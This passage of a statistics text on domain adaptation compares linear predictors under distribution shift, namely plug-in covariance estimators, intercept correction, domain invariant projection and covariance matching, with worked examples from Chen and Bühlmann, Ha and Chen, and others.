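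Classification has a method similar to the plug-in estimator. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the cross-covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $\pi$ is the share of ones and $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the difference between the two classes' feature means. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that this difference is the same in both domains and adjust a linear classifier with the target covariance. (They multiply by the inverse square root of each domain's covariance, so the result is not exactly the plug-in slope.) They tested object detectors on webcam images, using example objects photographed with a better camera. Mean average precision was 66.5 with the covariance and background mean of that camera's images, and 37.7 with those of 10,000 photographs from a general collection. A covariance from the wrong domain can evidently reduce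 precision a lot even when it comes from a large sample, although the background mean may account for some of the gap.

### Resetting the intercept

For any slope $\beta$, the best intercept in the target is $m_T-\beta^\top\mu_T$. The target features supply $\mu_T$, and if the outcome mean has not changed, the source supplies the rest:

$$\beta_0=m_S-\beta^\top\mu_T .$$

After a pure mean shift, nothing else needs to change.

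The anticausal example from Chen and Bühlmann shows the correction at work. The outcome has mean 0 in both domains, the slopes are $(2/5,2/5,0)$, and every feature mean falls from 1 to −1. The corrected intercept is $0-\tfrac25(-1)-\tfrac25(-1)=4/5$, which is the oracle intercept. Since $X_1=Y-1+\varepsilon_1$ and $X_2=Y-1+\varepsilon_2$ in the target, the prediction becomes

$$\tfrac25(X_1+X_2)+\tfrac45=\tfrac45Y+\tfrac25(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2).$$

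The error is $\tfrac15Y-\tfrac25(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$. With an outcome variance of 0.2 and noise variances of 0.1, its mean square is $0.008+0.032=0.040$, which is the oracle risk. The same correction completely removes the intercept error in the paper's Theorem 1, however large the shift.

Replacing source means and covariances with target ones does harm when the outcome mean shifts with the features. In the causal example, the replacement keeps the average prediction at 2, as DIP's constraint does, although the outcome mean has fallen to −2, and the risk rises from 0.200 to 16.200.

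An analyst who expects both means and covariances to change can make both adjustments at once:

$$\hat y(x)=m_S+c_S^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(x-\mu_T).$$

Everything that involves the outcome comes from the source, and everything that involves only the features comes from the target.

### The running example

The plug-in slope in the running example is

$$\beta_P=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4/9\\1/9\end{pmatrix}.$$

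Its predictions have variance $5/9$ in the target, so its risk is $v_T-2\beta_P^\top c_T+5/9$.

| Account | Risk of plug-in | Risk of source OLS | Oracle risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: outcome causes the features, second one noisier | 4/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| C: hidden variable disturbs second feature and outcome | 1 | 5/3 | 7/9 |

The plug-in estimator is optimal only under account B. Under account A, the variance of $X_2$ rises by 3, and because $X_2$ affects the outcome with coefficient $1/3$, its covariance with $Y$ rises by 1. The plug-in estimator treats the extra variance as noise, so it gives $X_2$ too little weight. Such errors can be large. If a single feature causes the outcome and the feature's variance quadruples, the plug-in estimator cuts a correct slope to a quarter of its size, and its excess risk is $(1-1/4)^2$, or 56%, of the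 outcome variance that the feature explains.

Under account C, the hidden variable $Z$ changes the cross-covariance. In Ha and Chen's model with a single $Z$, let $W$ be the vector of its effects on the feature noise and $w_Y$ its effect on the outcome. Then

$$c_T-c_S=(I-B)^{-1}(W+b\,w_Y)\,w_Y,$$

which is zero if $Z$ doesn't affect the outcome. Account C has $w_Y=-1/\sqrt3$ and $W+b\,w_Y=(0,\sqrt3)$, so the cross-covariance changes by $(0,-1)$.

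The plug-in estimator still has a lower risk than source OLS under account C, but only because $Z$ moves the second instrument and the outcome in opposite directions. If $Z$ moved them in the same direction, with effects of the same size, the covariance between $X_2$ and $Y$ would be 2 instead of 0. Source OLS would then be optimal, even though the features don't cause the outcome.

Two checks can reveal that account B is wrong. The first is that $c_S^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}c_S$, the variance of the predictions in the target domain, cannot exceed $v_S$. This holds because the outcome has the same variance in both domains if only the feature noise changes, and a best linear prediction never varies more than the outcome. The running example passes, since the prediction variance is $5/9$ and $v_S$ is 1. A single feature with source variance 2 and covariance 1 with the outcome would fail if its target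 variance were $1/2$, because the predictions would have variance 2. The second check, described for source OLS, uses a registry figure for the target outcome variance. In the running example, a figure of $4/3$ would rule out account B.

### Estimating the plug-in slope from samples

With $n$ source cases and $m$ unlabelled target cases, the procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the source averages from the source features and outcomes, and average the products of the deviations to get $\hat c_S$.
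2. Subtract the target averages from the target features, and compute their covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_T$.
3. Solve the linear system $\hat\Sigma_T\hat\beta=\hat c_S$.
4. Set the intercept to the source outcome average minus $\hat\beta^\top\hat\mu_T$.

The third step has a unique solution only if $\hat\Sigma_T$ is invertible, which requires more target cases than features.

For Gaussian data that satisfy the plug-in assumption, a first-order calculation gives the expected excess risk from errors in the slope:

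$$\frac{v_S\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T^{-1}\Sigma_S)+q}{n}+\frac{(p+1)\,q}{m},\qquad q=c_S^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}c_S .$$

The first term comes from estimating the cross-covariance and the second from estimating the target covariance. Under account B they are about $1.89/n$ and $1.67/m$. With 100 source cases and 100 target cases, the total is about 0.036, well below the 0.222 that source OLS loses by using the wrong slope. The number of target cases needed grows with the number of features. With fifty features, it takes about 5,100 target cases to reduce the second term to 1% of the variance of the predictions.

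Studies of semi-supervised regression, where the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, also examine how many unlabelled cases are enough. *Semi-Supervised linear regression* (2016) finds that an estimated covariance can improve on least squares as long as the unlabelled sample is not negligible next to the labelled one. The simulations in *Semi-supervised linear regression with missing covariates* (2026) use between 50 and 5,000 unlabelled cases, and the larger samples do as well as the exact covariance. When the outcome is noisy, even a small unlabelled sample helps.

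The plug-in estimator also has a cost when there was no shift to correct. In ordinary least squares, the sample covariance and the sample cross-covariance come from the same cases, so their errors largely cancel. Replacing one of them removes that benefit. Yuval and Rosset (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Empirical Risk Minimization*, work out the effect for Gaussian features with mean zero, a known covariance $\Sigma$ and noise variance $\sigma_r^2$. The expected excess risk is

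$$\frac{\sigma_r^2\,p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for least squares},\qquad \frac{\sigma_r^2\,p+(p+1)\,\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}{n}\ \text{ for the plug-in.}$$

In the source of the running example, with $n=100$, these are 0.007 and 0.027. The plug-in estimator has the lower risk only when the noise is large relative to the signal. Yuval and Rosset prove that its risk lies between the risk of least squares and the risk of ignoring the features, so in this setting it never beats both.

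Extra unlabelled source cases can restore most of the cancellation. If the analyst estimates $\Sigma_S$ from a large source sample and uses the second form of the estimator, $\hat\Sigma_T^{-1}\hat\Sigma_S\hat\beta_S$, the first term of the excess risk falls to $\sigma_r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T^{-1}\Sigma_S)/n$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is now the source residual variance. Under account B, this term is $0.44/n$ instead of $1.89/n$. Without extra source cases, the two forms of the estimator give identical slopes, because $\hat\Sigma_S\hat\beta_S=\hat c_S$.

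### Small eigenvalues and ridge regularisation

The principal directions of the target features are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_T$, and the eigenvalue $t_i$ is the variance of the features along direction $i$. If $\hat c_S$ is off by $e_i$ in that direction, the slope is off by $e_i/t_i$ and the excess risk is $e_i^2/t_i$. A small error in the cross-covariance can therefore cause a large excess risk in a direction where the target features hardly vary.

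The plug-in estimator has the opposite problem to source OLS. It does poorly where the target features vary much less than the source features, because the sampling error in $\hat c_S$ grows with the source variance.

Ridge regularisation adds a constant $\rho$ to every eigenvalue:

$$\hat\beta_\rho=(\hat\Sigma_T+\rho I)^{-1}\hat c_S .$$

This reduces the effect of sampling error but shrinks every coefficient by the factor $t_i/(t_i+\rho)$. If the true coefficient in direction $i$ is $a_i$ and the sampling variance of $\hat c_S$ there is $s_i$, the expected excess risk, treating $\Sigma_T$ as known, is

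$$\sum_i\frac{t_i\,(\rho^2a_i^2+s_i)}{(t_i+\rho)^2}.$$

Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01, both coefficients are $1/2$, and both sampling variances are 0.01. Without regularisation, the directions contribute 0.01 and 1 to the excess risk. With $\rho=0.1$, they contribute about 0.010 each, so shrinkage removes almost all the excess risk from the low-variance direction and barely increases it in the other. A much larger $\rho$ would also substantially shrink the coefficient in the high-variance direction. At $\rho=1$, that direction alone contributes 0.065.

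Sun and colleagues add 1 to the diagonals of both covariance matrices. In their image experiments, accuracy hardly changed when the added value varied between 0 and 1. In *DARE-GRAM*, Nejjar, Wang and Fink (2023) instead discard the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. They train neural networks on batches with fewer cases than features, so the matrix they need to invert is singular. Discarding a direction removes both its sampling error and any signal it carries.

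Ordinary cross-validation on the source would choose $\rho$ for the source feature covariance instead of the target's. An analyst who accepts the plug-in assumption can instead compute $\hat c_S$ from held-out source cases and choose the $\rho$ whose slope minimises $\beta^\top\hat\Sigma_T\beta-2\beta^\top\hat c_S$, which estimates the target risk without the constant $v_T$. This score cannot test the assumption, because with unlimited data the plug-in slope minimises it under all three accounts.

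## Matching the mean and variance of predictions across domains

The plug-in estimator uses the source cross-covariance in every direction, including those in which the features have changed. Domain invariant projection (DIP) keeps only combinations of features that have the same distribution in source and target, and regresses the source outcome on them. The hope is that these combinations also have the same relation to the outcome in both domains, which is true under some interventions and badly wrong under others.

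For a linear predictor, DIP is least squares on the source with a constraint:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_S\big[(Y-\beta_0-\beta^\top X)^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta^\top X\ \text{having the same distribution in source and target.}$$

In practice, analysts match only a few features of the distribution, most often the mean or the variance.

The idea predates its causal analysis. Chen and Bühlmann take their version from Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, who in 2013 compared the two domains' distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in average value over a set of smooth functions. Sun and colleagues' correlation alignment (CORAL) aligns the feature covariances of the two domains without dropping any direction. Chemists have a similar problem when they move a calibration from one instrument to another. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) addresses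 this by building combinations of features one at a time, choosing each to predict the source outcome well and to differ little between domains in its first and second moments.

### Matching the mean

Let $\delta=\mu_S-\mu_T$ be the difference between the feature means. The average prediction is the same in both domains if $\beta^\top\delta=0$, so the constraint excludes one direction. Let $Q$ be a matrix whose $p-1$ columns are perpendicular to $\delta$ and to one another, each of length 1. Every allowed slope then has the form $Qu$, and the problem is an ordinary regression of $Y$ on the $p-1$ features $Q^\top X$. Its solution is

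$$\beta_D=Q\,(Q^\top\Sigma_SQ)^{-1}Q^\top c_S .$$

Chen and Bühlmann study this estimator when the outcome causes the features, the intervention shifts only the means of the feature noise, and the outcome has mean zero in both domains. Write $H=(I-B)^{-1}$, so that $X=H(bY+a+\varepsilon_X)$. The prediction error is then

$$Y-\beta_0-\beta^\top X=(1-\beta^\top Hb)\,Y-\beta^\top H\varepsilon_X-(\beta_0+\beta^\top Ha).$$

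Only $a$ differs between the domains, and $\delta=H(a_S-a_T)$, so $\beta^\top Ha$ is the same in both under the constraint. Every allowed predictor therefore has the same error distribution in source and target, so the one with the lowest source risk also has the lowest target risk of any allowed predictor.

Their Theorem 1 gives that risk using a projection matrix. An equivalent form uses the angle $\theta$ between the noise shift $d=a_S-a_T$ and the effects $b$ of the outcome:

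$$R_T(\text{DIP})=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa\sin^2\theta},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{d^\top\Omega^{-1}b}{\sqrt{d^\top\Omega^{-1}d}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Omega^{-1}b}} .$$

As before, $\sigma^2$ is the outcome variance, $\Omega$ is the covariance of the feature noise, and $\kappa=\sigma^2b^\top\Omega^{-1}b$. Corollary 2 treats the case where the noise terms are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so $\theta$ is the ordinary geometric angle. If the shift is perpendicular to $b$, DIP reaches the oracle risk $\sigma^2/(1+\kappa)$ despite the constraint. If the shift is parallel to $b$, the constraint removes all the information the features contain about the outcome, and the risk is $\sigma^2$, the same as when predicting the mean.

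With many features, a shift in a random direction is unlikely to be nearly parallel to $b$. The average of $\cos^2\theta$ is $1/p$, so with $p=100$ features and $\kappa=4$, DIP's risk would typically be about $\sigma^2/4.96$, compared with $\sigma^2/5$ for the oracle.

Their second example has only three features and a less favourable angle. With $b=(1,1,0)$ and every feature mean falling by 2, $\cos^2\theta=2/3$ and DIP's risk is $0.2/(1+4/3)=0.086$. This is much lower than the 2.600 of source OLS, and also lower than the 0.200 of the causal coefficients, which are all zero because no feature causes the outcome. The DIP slopes are $(2/7,2/7,-4/7)$. The third feature carries no information about the outcome, but its mean shifts by the same amount as the other two, so subtracting it removes the shift but adds its noise to the prediction.

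DIP's risk does not depend on the size of the shift, so DIP beats source OLS only when the shift is large. If all three means fell by $s$, source OLS would have a risk of $0.040+0.64s^2$. DIP is better once $s$ exceeds about 0.27, roughly half a standard deviation of the first feature.

Mean matching can't achieve lower risk than resetting the intercept, which reaches the oracle risk under these assumptions. The theorem is still useful because the same reasoning applies to shifts that changing the intercept can't correct.

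Matching can also fail when the analyst matches the wrong quantity. Chen and Bühlmann illustrate this with a deliberately bad variant that replaces every feature by its absolute value. In their second example, the feature means are 1 in the source and −1 in the target, so the absolute values have the same distribution in both, and every slope satisfies the matching condition. But a higher outcome mostly raises the absolute values in the source and mostly lowers them in the target. The variant has a source risk of 0.044 and a target risk of 0.667, more than three times the risk of predicting zero for everyone. DIP needs the retained combinations to have the same distribution *given the outcome*. The analyst can't check this in the target, and matching the overall distribution guarantees it only under assumptions about the intervention.

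### Choosing among several sources

Unlike source OLS, DIP is guaranteed to have the same risk in the source and target domains, because the allowed predictors have the same error distribution in both (Chen and Bühlmann, Corollary 3). An analyst can therefore learn DIP's target risk without any target outcomes.

An analyst with several sources can therefore fit DIP between each source and the target and keep the predictor with the lowest source risk. Suppose the paper's second example had a second source whose noise means differ from the target's by $(2,-2,0)$. This shift is perpendicular to $b$, so DIP has a risk of 0.040 with the second source, compared with 0.086 with the first. The better source is the one whose difference from the target has least to do with the outcome, even if another source is closer to the target.

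Chen and Bühlmann also propose averaging the predictors, with weights proportional to $e^{-\eta s_k}$, where $s_k$ is the source risk of DIP fitted on source $k$. With $\eta=50$, the second source would get about 91% of the weight, and as $\eta$ grows the average approaches the predictor with the lowest source risk. Averaging can help in finite samples because it reduces sampling error, so a less suitable source may be worth including if it is very large.

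This rule can't protect against errors when the assumptions are violated. In the paper's first example, where the features cause the outcome, DIP's source risk is 0.333 and its target risk is 16.333. The two risks also differ if an intervention shifts the mean of the outcome.

### Matching the variance

When the intervention changes only variances, as in the running example, the feature means are equal across domains. Then $\delta=0$, every slope satisfies the mean-matching constraint, and DIP is identical to source OLS. Chen and Bühlmann suggest instead matching the standard deviation of the predictions, or the mean, standard deviation and lower quartile together, or the whole distribution through the maximum mean discrepancy. They test some of these variants in experiments but prove no guarantees for them.

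Ha and Chen supply a theory for matching the variance, which they call covariance matching. The predictions have variance $\beta^\top\Sigma_S\beta$ in the source and $\beta^\top\Sigma_T\beta$ in the target, so the constraint is

$$\beta^\top(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\,\beta=0 .$$

They consider an intervention that they call a confounded additive shift. The outcome causes the features, and $B$ and $b$ are the same in both domains. In the source, the noise terms are $\xi_X$ and $\xi_Y$, which are independent of each other. In the target, a hidden vector $Z$ with $r<p$ components adds to both:

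$$\varepsilon_X=\xi_X+WZ,\qquad \varepsilon_Y=\xi_Y+w_Y^\top Z .$$

The components of $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with one another and independent of $\xi_X$ and $\xi_Y$. The matrix $W$ and the vector $w_Y$ contain the effects of $Z$ on the features and on the outcome. Ha and Chen have in mind changes such as different lighting, a new scanner or a laboratory batch effect, which can alter hundreds of measurements through a few underlying factors.

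Solving the equations for the target features gives

$$X=H(b\,\xi_Y+\xi_X)+KZ,\qquad K=H(W+b\,w_Y^\top).$$

The first term has the same distribution as the source features. The second adds variance, so $\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S=KK^\top$. The prediction variances therefore differ by $\lVert K^\top\beta\rVert^2$, which is zero only if $K^\top\beta=0$. Requiring equal prediction variances is a single scalar constraint, but it excludes $r$ directions because the assumption also requires the columns of $K$ to be linearly independent.

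The analyst doesn't know $K$ but can find the same directions from the features. Let $V$ contain the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S$ with nonzero eigenvalues. They span the same space as the columns of $K$, so the constraint is $V^\top\beta=0$. Now let the columns of $Q$ span the directions perpendicular to $V$. The estimator has the same form as with mean matching, and Ha and Chen show how it relates to the oracle slope $\beta^\star$:

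$$\beta_D=Q(Q^\top\Sigma_SQ)^{-1}Q^\top c_S=Q(Q^\top\Sigma_TQ)^{-1}Q^\top c_T=\beta^\star-\Sigma_T^{-1}V(V^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}V)^{-1}V^\top\beta^\star .$$

The second expression is the best slope in the target among those that satisfy the constraint. So the analyst finds it without observing outcomes in the target, even though the hidden factor also affects the outcome.

This works because $Q^\top K=0$, so the retained features $Q^\top X$ do not depend on $Z$. The factor still adds $w_Y^\top Z$ to the outcome, but that term is independent of the retained features and acts as extra noise. It leaves their covariance with the outcome unchanged, $Q^\top c_T=Q^\top c_S$, and raises the risk of every allowed predictor by the same amount, $\lVert w_Y\rVert^2$. In account C, for example, $Z$ affects the first instrument both directly and through $Y$, and the two effects cancel. Only the second instrument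 varies with $Z$, and the constraint removes it.

The extra noise changes the rule for choosing among sources. If every source satisfies the assumption, the target risk of each predictor is its source risk plus $v_T-v_S$. The unknown $v_T$ is the same for every predictor, so the analyst should compare sources by their risk minus their outcome variance.

The estimator is useless in one case where the assumption holds. If $Z$ affects the outcome, and affects the features only through the outcome, then $W=0$ and every column of $K$ is a multiple of $Hb$. The source cross-covariance is also a multiple of $Hb$, so excluding that direction discards all the information about the outcome, and the slope is zero.

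However, the estimator remains the best allowed predictor in some systems that Ha and Chen do not consider. Apart from excluding some directions, it requires only that $Q^\top c_T=Q^\top c_S$. Suppose that the features cause the outcome with fixed coefficients $\omega$ and that there is no hidden confounder. The cross-covariance then changes by $(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\omega$. Multiplying this by $Q^\top$ gives zero, so the condition holds. The formula of García Meixide and Ríos Insua gives the same result when there is a hidden confounder whose covariance with the features doesn't change. Source OLS and the plug-in estimator each fill in every entry of the missing cross-covariance, while covariance matching carries over only the part in the retained directions and gives up any use of the rest.

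### The price of the constraint

Giving up directions has a cost even when all the assumptions hold. Substituting $\beta_D-\beta^\star$ from the closed form into the formula for excess risk gives

$$R_T(\beta_D)-R_T(\beta^\star)=(V^\top\beta^\star)^\top(V^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}V)^{-1}(V^\top\beta^\star).$$

If $V$ has a single column, excluding that direction increases the target risk by the square of the oracle's coefficient in that direction, multiplied by the variance of the target features in that direction that the retained features can't predict. The increase is therefore small if the oracle's coefficient is small or if the retained features predict most of the variance in the excluded direction. It is zero exactly when $V^\top\beta^\star=0$.

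Suppose two instruments measure $Y$ with equal precision, and a disturbance in the target raises one reading and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum of the two readings is unaffected, and the oracle uses only the sum, so matching loses no accuracy. Source OLS also uses only the sum, so it was already optimal. More generally, if the cross-covariance stays fixed and matching loses no accuracy, source OLS and the plug-in estimator also have the oracle slope. When a hidden factor also affects the outcome, covariance matching can be the only optimal method of the three.

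In the running example, the only nonzero entry of $\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S$ is 3, the increase in the variance of $X_2$. So $V=(0,1)$ and the constraint removes $X_2$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ in the source gives the slopes $(1/2,0)$. In the target, the variance of $X_2$ not explained by $X_1$ is $5-1/2=9/2$, so removing $X_2$ raises the mean squared error above the oracle's by $9/2$ times the square of the oracle weight on $X_2$. That weight is $1/3$, $1/9$ and $-1/9$ in the three accounts.

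| Account | Price of the constraint | Risk of covariance matching | Risk of plug-in | Risk of source OLS | Oracle risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: outcome causes the features, second one noisier | 1/18 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| C: hidden variable disturbs second feature and outcome | 1/18 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/3 | 7/9 |

Covariance matching beats both other estimators only under account C. Under account A, it discards a cause of the outcome, and its risk is two and a half times that of source OLS. Under account B, it beats source OLS but not the plug-in estimator, because the second instrument has become noisier but still contains some information.

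Covariance matching isn't optimal even under account C. The oracle puts a negative weight on $X_2$ because a high $X_2$ suggests a high $Z$, which lowers the outcome. Without target outcomes, the analyst can't learn the direction or strength of $Z$'s effect. Using the slopes $(1/2,0)$ amounts to guessing that the covariance between $X_2$ and $Y$ is $1/2$. If $Z$ affected the outcome half as strongly as it does in account C, that guess would be correct and covariance matching would be optimal.

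One formula connects the three estimators. An analyst can replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise the source risk plus $\lambda\,\beta^\top(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\beta$. As long as the covariance difference has no negative eigenvalues, the solution is

$$\beta_\lambda=\big(\Sigma_S+\lambda(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\big)^{-1}c_S .$$

This is source OLS at $\lambda=0$, the plug-in estimator at $\lambda=1$, and covariance matching in the limit as $\lambda$ grows. In the running example the slopes are $(1+3\lambda,\,1)/(3+6\lambda)$, so the weight on $X_2$ falls from $1/3$ at $\lambda=0$ to $1/9$ at $\lambda=1$ and then towards 0, but never becomes negative. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also use a penalty, but to learn a subspace that balances stability against predictive power.

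### When shifts cancel

The argument so far assumes that $\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S$ has no negative eigenvalues. It also works if none are positive, as when a disturbance in the source is absent from the target. If the matrix has eigenvalues of both signs, a combination of features can have the same variance in both domains even though every feature in it has changed.

The simplest case is a covariance difference of

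$$\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The slope $(1,1)$ passes the variance test because $1-1=0$. The variance of the first feature has risen by as much as the variance of the second has fallen.

Whether this does harm again depends on something we can't learn from the features. Suppose two instruments measure an outcome of variance 1, with noise variances of 1 and 2 in the source and 2 and 1 in the target. The best source slopes that pass the test are $(2/7,2/7)$, and their risk is $3/7$ in both domains. That is close to the oracle's target risk of $2/5$ and better than the 0.52 of source OLS, so the cancellation helps here.

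Suppose instead that the extra noise on the first instrument is a hidden variable that lowers the outcome as much as it raises the reading. The features have the same distribution as before, so the analyst chooses the same slopes. In the target, the features' covariances with the outcome are now 0 and 1. The outcome has variance 2 and the target risk is also 2, so the predictor does no better than predicting the mean. The predictions have the same variance in both domains, but their relation to the outcome has changed.

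Excluding every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, as Ha and Chen do, would avoid this. But here that means excluding both directions, which leaves nothing to predict with. The same problem arises when the intervention changes $b$, the effects of the outcome on the features. If the noise and the outcome variance stay the same, the covariance difference is

$$\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S=\sigma^2H\big(b_Tb_T^\top-b_Sb_S^\top\big)H^\top .$$

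This matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless $b_T$ and $b_S$ are parallel. The two eigenvectors span a plane that contains $Hb_S$, the direction of the source cross-covariance, so excluding both eigenvectors gives a slope of zero. Ha and Chen warn that DIP can fail severely under this kind of intervention.

An analyst should therefore check the signs of the eigenvalues before using covariance matching. A confounded additive shift can only add variance, so a clearly negative eigenvalue rules out such a shift. Passing the check doesn't confirm one, since the running example passes under all three accounts.

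### Estimating the excluded directions

With finite samples, Ha and Chen compute the slope as follows:

1. Centre the features in each domain and compute $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\hat\Sigma_T$. Outcomes play no part in this step, so unlabelled source cases can contribute to it.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma_T-\hat\Sigma_S$ and put the $r$ with the largest eigenvalues, in absolute value, into $\hat V$.
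3. Take a basis $\hat Q$ of the directions perpendicular to $\hat V$, regress the centred source outcomes on $\hat Q^\top X$, and multiply the resulting coefficients by $\hat Q$.

If the feature means have also shifted, the analyst can add the mean difference to the excluded directions. If the outcome mean hasn't changed, though, resetting the intercept with the target means is better because it doesn't exclude another direction.

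Sampling error makes every eigenvalue of the estimated difference nonzero, so the analyst has to decide how many of them reflect a real shift. This is easy if $r$ eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero. Ha and Chen call the distance between the two groups the eigen-gap. They prove that the smallest real eigenvalue is at least

$$\lambda_{\text{gap}}=\lambda_r\big((W+bw_Y^\top)(W+bw_Y^\top)^\top\big)\cdot\lambda_{\min}(H^\top H),$$

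where $\lambda_r$ is the $r$th largest eigenvalue and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest. The gap is small if one component of $Z$ has only a weak effect on the features, or if two components affect them in nearly the same way.

The error in the estimated directions is inversely proportional to the gap $\lambda_{\text{gap}}$ and to the square root of the number of cases per feature. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of cases needed for the same precision. In the running example, the gap is 3, and with 100 Gaussian cases from each domain the estimated direction is typically off by about 0.13 radians, or 8 degrees. If the variance of $X_2$ had risen only from 2 to 2.5, the gap would be 0.5, and the same precision would require about 2,500 cases from each domain.

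For a shift that small, the analyst may do better to use the source fit unchanged. Under account B with a target variance of 2.5, source OLS has a risk of 0.389 and the oracle has a risk of 0.375. Covariance matching still discards all of $X_2$, and its risk is still 0.5. Like mean matching, it loses all the predictive information in a direction even when the features have shifted only slightly along it.

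The constraint can also account for most of the excess risk that remains after a large shift. In simulations with 100 features and a hidden factor of five components, Ha and Chen report an average excess risk of 53.6 for source OLS and 24.9 for covariance matching. When they use labelled target cases to adjust the slope in the five directions that the constraint affects, the excess risk falls to 0.28, so nearly all of the 24.9 came from the constraint and not from sampling error.

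## Learning a stable subspace when a hidden factor affects both features and outcome

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues replace the hard constraint of covariance matching with a penalty, so the analyst can choose how much predictive power to give up for stability. They also use a different causal model, in which the features cause the outcome and a hidden factor affects both features and outcome in the source and target domains.

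### The model and its moving slope

The model has two equations:

$$Y=\beta_c^\top X+\gamma^\top E+U,\qquad X=\Theta Z+\Delta E+W .$$

The hidden factor $E$ has $r$ components, and only its distribution differs between the domains. It affects the features through $\Delta$ and the outcome directly through $\gamma$. A second unobserved variable $Z$, with $k$ components, affects the features through $\Theta$. (In Ha and Chen's model the disturbance is $Z$, but here it is $E$.) $U$ and $W$ are noise, and the components of $W$ are uncorrelated, each with variance $\tau^2$. All four variables are independent of one another.

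In the data on European regions, historical urbanisation is a natural candidate for $E$ and the quality of early institutions for $Z$. $Z$ is similar to an instrumental variable, which affects the features but is unrelated to the confounder. Instruments and the external variables used in anchor regression normally have to be recorded, but here the analyst only has to assume that $Z$ exists.

Take all variables as centred, and let $\Lambda$ be the covariance matrix of $E$, with value $\Lambda_S$ in the source and $\Lambda_T$ in the target. The covariance between $X$ and $E$ is $\Delta\Lambda$, so $c=\Sigma\beta_c+\Delta\Lambda\gamma$. If the columns of $\Theta$ and $\Delta$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the best slope in a domain is

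$$\Sigma^{-1}c=\beta_c+\Delta(\Lambda+\tau^2I)^{-1}\Lambda\gamma .$$

With a single hidden factor of variance $\lambda$, the second term is $\Delta\gamma$ times $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau^2)$. That fraction is the share of the variance of $\Delta^\top X$ that comes from $E$. In the regression, $\Delta^\top X$ serves partly as a noisy measurement of $E$, and the measurement improves as $E$ varies more. If $\tau^2=1$ and $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 9, the fraction rises from $1/2$ to $9/10$. More generally, Proposition 1 of the paper states that whenever $\Lambda_S\neq\Lambda_T$, the best slopes differ for some value of $\gamma$.

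Reweighting the source cases can't fix this. If $E$, $Z$ and $W$ are Gaussian, the conditional mean of the outcome is linear in each domain, so a regression with weights that depend only on the features still gives the source slope, as in the running example. The correct weight for a case would be the ratio of the target and source densities of $E$, but the analyst doesn't observe $E$.

The formula of García Meixide and Ríos Insua fails here too, because the covariance between the features and the outcome noise is $\Delta\Lambda\gamma$, which changes with $\Lambda$. The correct version replaces the causal slope with a different vector:

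$$c_T=c_S+(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\,a,\qquad a=\beta_c+\Delta\gamma .$$

The running example fits this model under all three accounts. Let $\beta_c=(1/3,1/3)$, and let $E$ affect only $X_2$, with variance 0 in the source and 3 in the target. The missing covariance between $X_2$ and $Y$ is then $2+3\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to $0$, $-1/3$ and $-2/3$ gives the target distributions of accounts A, B and C respectively, including the outcome variances, so an analyst who adopts the model still has to guess $\gamma$.

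### Restricting the regression to the stable subspace

The combinations $\Theta^\top X=Z+\Theta^\top W$ do not contain $E$. When we regress the outcome on these $k$ combinations alone, the hidden factor only adds noise that is unrelated to them. Proposition 2 shows that the solution is $\Theta\Theta^\top\beta_c$ in both domains, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If $\beta_c$ lies within the stable subspace, this restricted regression recovers the causal slope.

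The result assumes that $\Theta$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, but the invariance holds without this assumption. Any regression restricted to directions perpendicular to $\Delta$ has the same solution in both domains, although the solution may not be a projection of $\beta_c$. In the running example, where $Z$ affects both features equally, the solution is the covariance-matching slope $(1/2,0)$.

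Having the same solution in both domains doesn't make it a good one. Proposition 3 gives the exact condition under which the restricted regression has a lower target risk than source OLS, assuming that $\Theta$ and $\Delta$ together span all the features. With a single hidden factor, the predictors differ only in their coefficient on $\Delta^\top X$. Write $b=\Delta^\top\beta_c$ for the causal part of that coefficient, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ for the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau^2)$ in each domain. The restricted regression sets the coefficient to 0, source OLS sets it to $b+f_S\gamma$, and the oracle uses $b+f_T\gamma$. The restriction therefore helps exactly when the oracle's coefficient is closer to zero than to the source coefficient:

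$$|b+f_T\gamma|<|f_T-f_S|\,|\gamma| .$$

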